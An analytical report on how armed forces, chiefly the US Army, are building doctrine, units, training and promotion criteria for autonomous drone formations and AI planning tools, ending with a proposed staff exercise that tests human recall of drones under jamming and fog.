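The Army issued a 46-page guide, *How the Army Fights*, on 7 October. It covers drones and AI, builds on existing doctrine and applies only to the Army, according to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026). The Army wants AI to process sensor data and shorten the time between finding a target and firing. It also admits in the guide that its communications depend too much on vulnerable satellite links, which is one of the main reasons a formation would need instructions for acting alone.

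Neither document is joint doctrine for autonomous formations, so the first half of Petraeus and Flanagan's complaint still holds, judging by the public record. Bondar and Mande of CSIS go further and want doctrine to cover the software that selects targets as well as the machines that strike them. Scale AI, a supplier, complains that work on doctrine, staffs and training is moving "but not yet together".

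### Slow manuals and fast software

Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine, according to *The Autonomous Battlefield*. The Pentagon needs at least 15 months to revise its core doctrine. The targeting document took similarly long, as its previous revision came in September 2024, 19 months before the current one. Software updated every two weeks would have changed about 40 times in that period.

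Much of doctrine should outlast any version of the software, so the comparison exaggerates the problem a little. The rules that silence means refusal near a school and that a named officer must approve the limits don't depend on which update a drone is running. But advice about how to fly under a particular kind of jamming may be useless within a month. A force could keep lasting rules in a manual and short-lived advice in a document that units can rewrite themselves.

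Even the lasting rules can take too long to write. Petraeus and Flanagan cite one exception, the 2006 Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual, which Petraeus oversaw as a general and which appeared ten months after drafting began. By then the United States had been fighting in Iraq for more than three years. The two want armed forces to move that quickly before a war starts, and they propose interim guidance, dedicated units, and concept writers who work alongside operational units.

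Interim guidance would let theatre commanders, such as the admiral in charge of the Pacific, publish provisional concepts for units to test without waiting for the full joint process. No public example of such guidance for autonomous formations has appeared. *How the Army Fights* shows that a service can issue guidance outside the usual manuals, but it came from the top of the Army and doesn't let one theatre try something different. Letting theatres differ helps the military learn, but it makes it harder to move units between them. A unit that moves from Europe to the Pacific could arrive with drones programmed, and troops accustomed, to follow the wrong rule for what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. Interim guidance therefore needs an expiry date and a short list of rules that no theatre may change.

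Militaries have made the most progress in creating dedicated units. Ryan notes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that Ukraine and Russia have both created separate organisations for drone warfare. Their experience supports concentrating people who understand drones, but most of their drones still have pilots, so neither country has yet tested a dedicated force of autonomous formations.

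The United States is now following them. By late April 2026 US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, was setting up an autonomous warfare command, according to Joint Base San Antonio. In July Hegseth put the Pentagon's scattered drone offices under a single manager, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. In September he ordered the creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command and made that manager responsible for planning it. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says a joint task force will handle testing, training and deployment in the meantime. The president can create the command himself, but the budget powers Hegseth wants may need a new law.

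The Pentagon's planned command for autonomous warfare may soon be responsible for writing the missing doctrine. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), written when the Pentagon was still planning a smaller command, predicted that it would take permanent responsibility for doctrine and requirements. It also puts the Pentagon's 2027 request for drones and defences against them at close to $74 billion. If Congress approves the request, much of the equipment could be on order before the command exists.

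Ukraine's drone innovation teams serve alongside front-line units, which offers a working model for placing concept writers with fighting units. Petraeus and Flanagan contrast this with the American habit of sending lessons through headquarters months later. The nearest American equivalent is Swarm Forge, a project in the Pentagon's January AI strategy that pairs combat units with technology developers, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"*. A developer who watches a unit struggle can fix the software, but someone still has to write down what the unit learned so that other units can use it.

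Petraeus and Flanagan also observe that Russia adapts faster than any Western institution, though it has no coherent doctrine for any of this. An army at war can evidently learn without manuals, at least when it fights along one front and accepts terrible losses. That is a poor model for an alliance of 32 countries that have to fight together from the first day.

A separate command may lead ordinary units to leave drones to the specialists. To guard against this, the Army also plans to put autonomous units into its aviation, armour, artillery, supply and engineer formations. The new command would support the regional commands rather than fight its own wars. An admiral in the Pacific could then borrow a formation whose limits, software and habits another headquarters had shaped, and would be responsible for what it did. The admiral's staff would need the authority to inspect and rewrite those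 limits before accepting the formation.

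## What commanders and operators would have to learn

A staff authorized to rewrite a formation's limits also has to know how to write good ones. Delegating to machines requires at least five skills, and each of the three proposals depends on some of them more than others.

| Skill | Example | Proposal that depends on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Writing limits precise enough for a machine | Stating whether a 500-metre rule applies when the drone decides or when the warhead lands | Preset limits |
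| Judging when a system is outside its tested conditions | Knowing that nobody tested the drones in fog, and noticing the fog | Preset limits; machines as subordinates |
| Fighting with links cut | Keeping soldiers away from drones that no one can reach | Preset limits; machines as subordinates |
| Challenging a recommendation | Finding evidence against a target in a source the software did not use | A person's judgement in each use of force |
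| Taking authority back | Recalling a formation before it does harm | Machines as subordinates |

Officers already learn to write orders, but mission command teaches them to be brief and leave the method to the subordinate. A drone needs the method spelled out, so for the same operation a colonel might give a captain two sentences on the purpose and the drones several pages of definitions and exceptions. In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, Petraeus and Flanagan call for commanders who can program algorithms or direct programmers. Most will probably direct programmers, so they mainly need to know what to ask, such as what the drone does if nobody responds to its request for a decision.

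To judge whether a system is outside its tested conditions, someone has to know both those conditions and the current ones. Often no single person does. For example, a technician may have read the test report while a soldier at the river can see the fog, so the staff has to combine what they know.

Commanders also have to learn when to leave a machine alone. In a 2025 thesis summarized in Air University's *Mission Command*, a collection of summaries of student papers, Major Salvatore Corrado found that senior leaders with a lot of live data feel compelled to step in when a subordinate departs slightly from what they expected. In a 2021 paper from the same collection, Captain Nathanial Catt distinguishes misuse, which is trusting an unreliable system, from disuse, which is distrusting a reliable one. Training that punishes only misuse will teach officers to recall every system, including the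 reliable ones.

### Three weeks for leaders, eighteen for technicians

In February 2026 the US Army began a three-week trial course called the Robotic Autonomous Systems Leader Tactics Course at Fort Benning, Georgia. According to *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026), it accepts officers from first lieutenant to major, and sergeants first class and above. In the first week, students learn about ground robots and write a plan as a company commander, while an instructor plays an enemy who adapts to it. The second week covers small drones, the radio spectrum, weather and terrain, and ends with a defensive exercise. The third week covers leadership and ethics, and then students practice an attack.

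The Army planned three of these courses in fiscal 2026. DroneXL (2026), citing Stars and Stripes, reports that most students are new captains preparing to command companies, and that the Army wants 18 students per class the following year. Three classes of that size would train 54 leaders a year. Neither account says how many have graduated.

The course director wants commanders to stop assigning tasks that exceed what operators and machines can handle. To do that, they need to know a system's limits. Lessons on the electromagnetic spectrum should also help when communication links fail. But the course outline doesn't mention practice in writing limits for a machine or in taking authority back from it.

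New soldiers at Fort Benning now get ten hours of drone familiarisation (Snyder, 2026, *Fort Benning integrates virtual drone training into OSUT program of instruction*). Some go on to a one-week operator course with 22 hours of live flying (U.S. Army, *Fort Benning prepares Soldiers to fly, fight with drones*).

Army special operations forces train their specialists for much longer. *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes the Army's 18-week course on building and adapting robots, which includes machine learning and sensor processing. The course ends with a two-week exercise against a live opponent who can act freely. The first class graduated in May. In October, the first ten warrant officers, who are technical specialists, graduated in a new robotics specialty that the rest of the Army is considering adopting (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics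 Technician Integrators*). Robotics technicians will advise commanders on how best to use autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*).

The adviser therefore gets six times as much training as the commander. Armies divide legal knowledge in a similar way, which works as long as the commander can reach the lawyer. A company commander cut off by jamming has only those three weeks of training to rely on.

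Ukrainian crews learn much of this in combat, where they quickly see whether the instructions they gave a drone for responding to jamming worked. Combat probably teaches them more about keeping a drone on its task than about protecting civilians, because a crew soon learns that its drone missed a tank but may never learn that it hit the wrong house.

### AI at the staff college

The US Army's Command and General Staff College prepares officers for senior staff jobs. In 2026 it introduced a 48-hour elective in which students learn how developers build and train language models, then build their own AI agents. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* reports that 130 students took it, nearly two-thirds of whom had little or no experience using AI in operations. The year's class had 951 graduates, according to DVIDS's *CAC Commander emphasizes influence of a field grade officer at CGSOC graduation*,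 so about one in seven took the elective. The instructors expect the number of graduates proficient in AI to nearly triple next year, and some of the first lessons will move into the core course.

One instructor, Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Williams, calls AI "just another weapon system" and compares the elective to learning how a rifle works. The comparison works poorly for malfunctions, because a soldier knows immediately when a rifle jams, while a made-up fuel figure from a language model looks the same as a correct one. Knowing how models work helps an officer expect such errors, but to spot one, the officer also has to know roughly how much fuel a battalion uses.

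Petraeus and Flanagan would add autonomous operations to the war games that staff and war colleges already run, instead of starting separate programs. In the Pacific game at the Army War College in July 2025, for example, players took half an hour to notice that the model's plan did not account for their resources. They are more likely to remember that than a warning in a lecture.

### Two million users

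Most people in the department encounter AI through GenAI.mil, a platform that has offered commercial language models for unclassified work since December 2025. Hegseth told all staff to learn the tool and start using it in their work at once, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

AI use spread quickly in the Pentagon. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI, up from 80,000 in December (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). The GenAI.mil platform had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). In September, a senior official said it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*,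 2026).

In June, Michael also said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list. That is one sign-up for every 30 users. The ratio is only a rough guide, because some people who signed up may not finish, and it's unclear whether the 50,000 includes people who take the department's free on-demand lessons. DefenseScoop has reported that some users and experts warned that there seemed to be a lack of rigorous training before the release.

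Most of this work has little to do with command. Christina Dance, an industry adviser at the software company Workday, told MeriTalk that the department is aiming its agents at "paperwork-type pain points", and an error in a job description does little damage. But Michael also said AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, and staff who do that work themselves also learn what is in the documents.

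### Whether AI removes the practice that forms commanders

Clausewitz called a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly *coup d'œil*, or the inward eye. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that officers develop it through education, experience and repeated practice in making their own decisions. An officer who keeps deferring to software loses that practice. They add that when everyone uses similar models, fewer people see the situation differently, so a force is less likely to recognise deception or surprise.

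Suppose a young staff officer writes 50 plans in two years, and a superior finds fault with most of them. The officer learns why plans fail. Another officer who spends those two years approving 50 plans written by software learns what the software's plans look like, which is useful, but gets much less practice at making a plan without it.

Yet AI could also give officers more practice. Few get to command a large exercise often, but software could let a captain plan a battle every week, fight it against a simulated enemy and see the result the same day. The captain would have to write a plan before seeing the machine's, because using the software as a shortcut would reduce practice. Whether officers get more practice overall depends on how schools and headquarters use the software.

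Brittain-Hale and Soldaat rely on Clausewitz and on research into automation bias. They cite findings that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations are wrong. These findings show how people respond to advice, but not whether their judgement gets worse over the years. Patriot is the nearest military example, but the Army both cut its crews' training and left them to monitor the system, so its history can't show how much of the problem came from lack of practice.

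An army could measure the effect directly by letting one group of captains use planning software freely for six months while requiring another group to write a plan before opening it. Both groups would then plan against a live opponent, once with the software and once without, and judges who didn't know which group had written each plan would score them. If the captains who had used the software freely did worse only when planning without it, the army would have to weigh that loss against how often it expects the software to fail.

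Measurements of pilots or doctors would apply only partly to commanders. Pilots and doctors repeat similar tasks many times and often find out soon whether they were right, but a commander makes few large decisions and may never learn whether another choice would have been better. Studies of experienced people also measure how a skill fades, while Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry about officers who never acquire it. A lieutenant who has always planned with software would have no earlier skill to recover.

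Their remedies include written records of commanders' reasons for their decisions, people assigned to challenge the reasoning, and a way to work without the software. In Small Wars Journal, James Lacey, who expects AI to control military operations entirely, also wants officers to understand war as deeply as possible at every level. The order he has in mind for the machines would be worthless if the people who wrote it did not understand war.

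### Whom to promote

Petraeus and Flanagan want armed forces to identify and promote both officers who excel at traditional command and staff work and officers who can command software subordinates. In the US Army, the selection of battalion commanders would be the obvious place to start. Close to 90% of generals once commanded a battalion, according to an article from the Modern War Institute, so if selection boards ignore a skill at that point, few generals will have it later.

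A different approach would leave the technical work to specialists. In *Our Generals Are Not Even Good at Tactics*, Vandergriff favours separate promotion tracks for command, staff and technical officers. His argument isn't about AI, but separate tracks would suit the new robotics technicians, who could build a career without competing for command. Commanders would still need to understand the limits, because they sign them.

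Deciding what a promotion board should count is harder. The number of agents an officer has built is easy to count but is a poor measure of command. Counting targets struck would reward officers who rarely question a recommendation. An officer who recalls a formation just before it makes a mistake may have no evidence of good judgment, because the mistake never happened. Good results may also be due to a better version of the software. A board would learn more from an exercise in which the evaluators know what went wrong and when the officer could have known.

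### A night at the river

The following illustrative exercise uses the corridor order, in which armed drones hold off enemy tanks until 07:00 while a brigade withdraws across a river. The drones and weapons are simulated, but the staff and the opposing commander are real people. Controllers know everything happening in the valley.

The staff writes the order in the evening, and a separate team programs the drones from the text alone. Controllers then give the commander ten situations, such as a tank parked beside an ambulance. The commander writes down what the drones should do in each, and the controllers compare the answers with what the drones do.

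The drones launch at 04:00. At 04:15 the planning software recommends a strike on an enemy fuel depot just outside the corridor. The recommendation is deliberately wrong. The building is now a clinic, as a patrol report in the headquarters shows. Several sound recommendations arrive in the same half hour.

Jamming cuts the link to the drones at 04:40. They continue within their limits, and the staff has to mark their probable positions on a map and keep soldiers out of their way.

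At 05:05 a battalion at the river reports thick fog by radio. The testers never flew the drones in fog, where the drones' software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles. The order prohibits strikes on tractors, but the drones cannot apply the rule to tractors they have misidentified. The link returns at 05:20 and drops again at 05:26. At 05:35 families on tractors enter the corridor, and the drones attack them unless someone has recalled the formation.

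| Event | What to measure | Result that should narrow the delegation |
|---|---|---|
| The written order | Situations in which the drones do something the commander would forbid | Even one: no launch until the staff rewrites the order and repeats the test |
| Wrong recommendation | Whether anyone objects, how soon and on what evidence; how many sound recommendations the staff rejects | The staff approves the clinic: every target needs a check against a separate source |
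| Lost link | Distance between the drones' marked and actual positions; soldiers sent into their path | Soldiers enter their path: a smaller area or less time without contact |
| Fog | Minutes to notice, decide and send the recall | The recall is late: no flights in fog, and drones that stop themselves when visibility falls below the tested level |

The time when a staff notices the danger from the fog and the time when it decides what to do should be recorded separately, because delays at each step need different remedies. One staff might notice the danger at 05:14, decide at 05:19 and recall the drones as soon as the link returns. Another might notice at 05:10 but argue until 05:28, when the link has been lost again. The second staff noticed earlier but decided too late, so it needs a rule about who may order a recall. A third staff might leave the fog report unread in a log, and more practice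 in decision-making would not fix that.

Some staffs should run the same night exercise without the fog or the wrong recommendation. If a staff recalls its drones in that version too, it has left the crossing undefended for no reason. Controllers should also vary the faults and hold some runs at the end of a long shift, because rested people who expect a planted fault check more carefully than usual.

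A force that wants a person to approve every strike can run the same night's scenario with drones that stop when the link fails. The families would be safe from the drones while the link was down, and controllers could count how many tanks reached the river before the brigade had crossed. Running both versions would show the drawbacks of each proposal, at least for this valley.

The commander should agree in writing beforehand which results will narrow the delegation, because afterwards a headquarters that wants its drones will excuse a failure. Even if ten staffs all recall the drones in time, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence, and 30 successes without a failure would lower that limit only to about 10%. A single failure when the warning was available is therefore enough reason to withdraw authority in those conditions, while restoring it should take repeated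 successes.

A pass also applies only to the people and software tested. If the software changes every two weeks, a force can't repeat the full exercise each time, but it can rerun the ten situations overnight and repeat the full exercise only after a major update or a change of staff.
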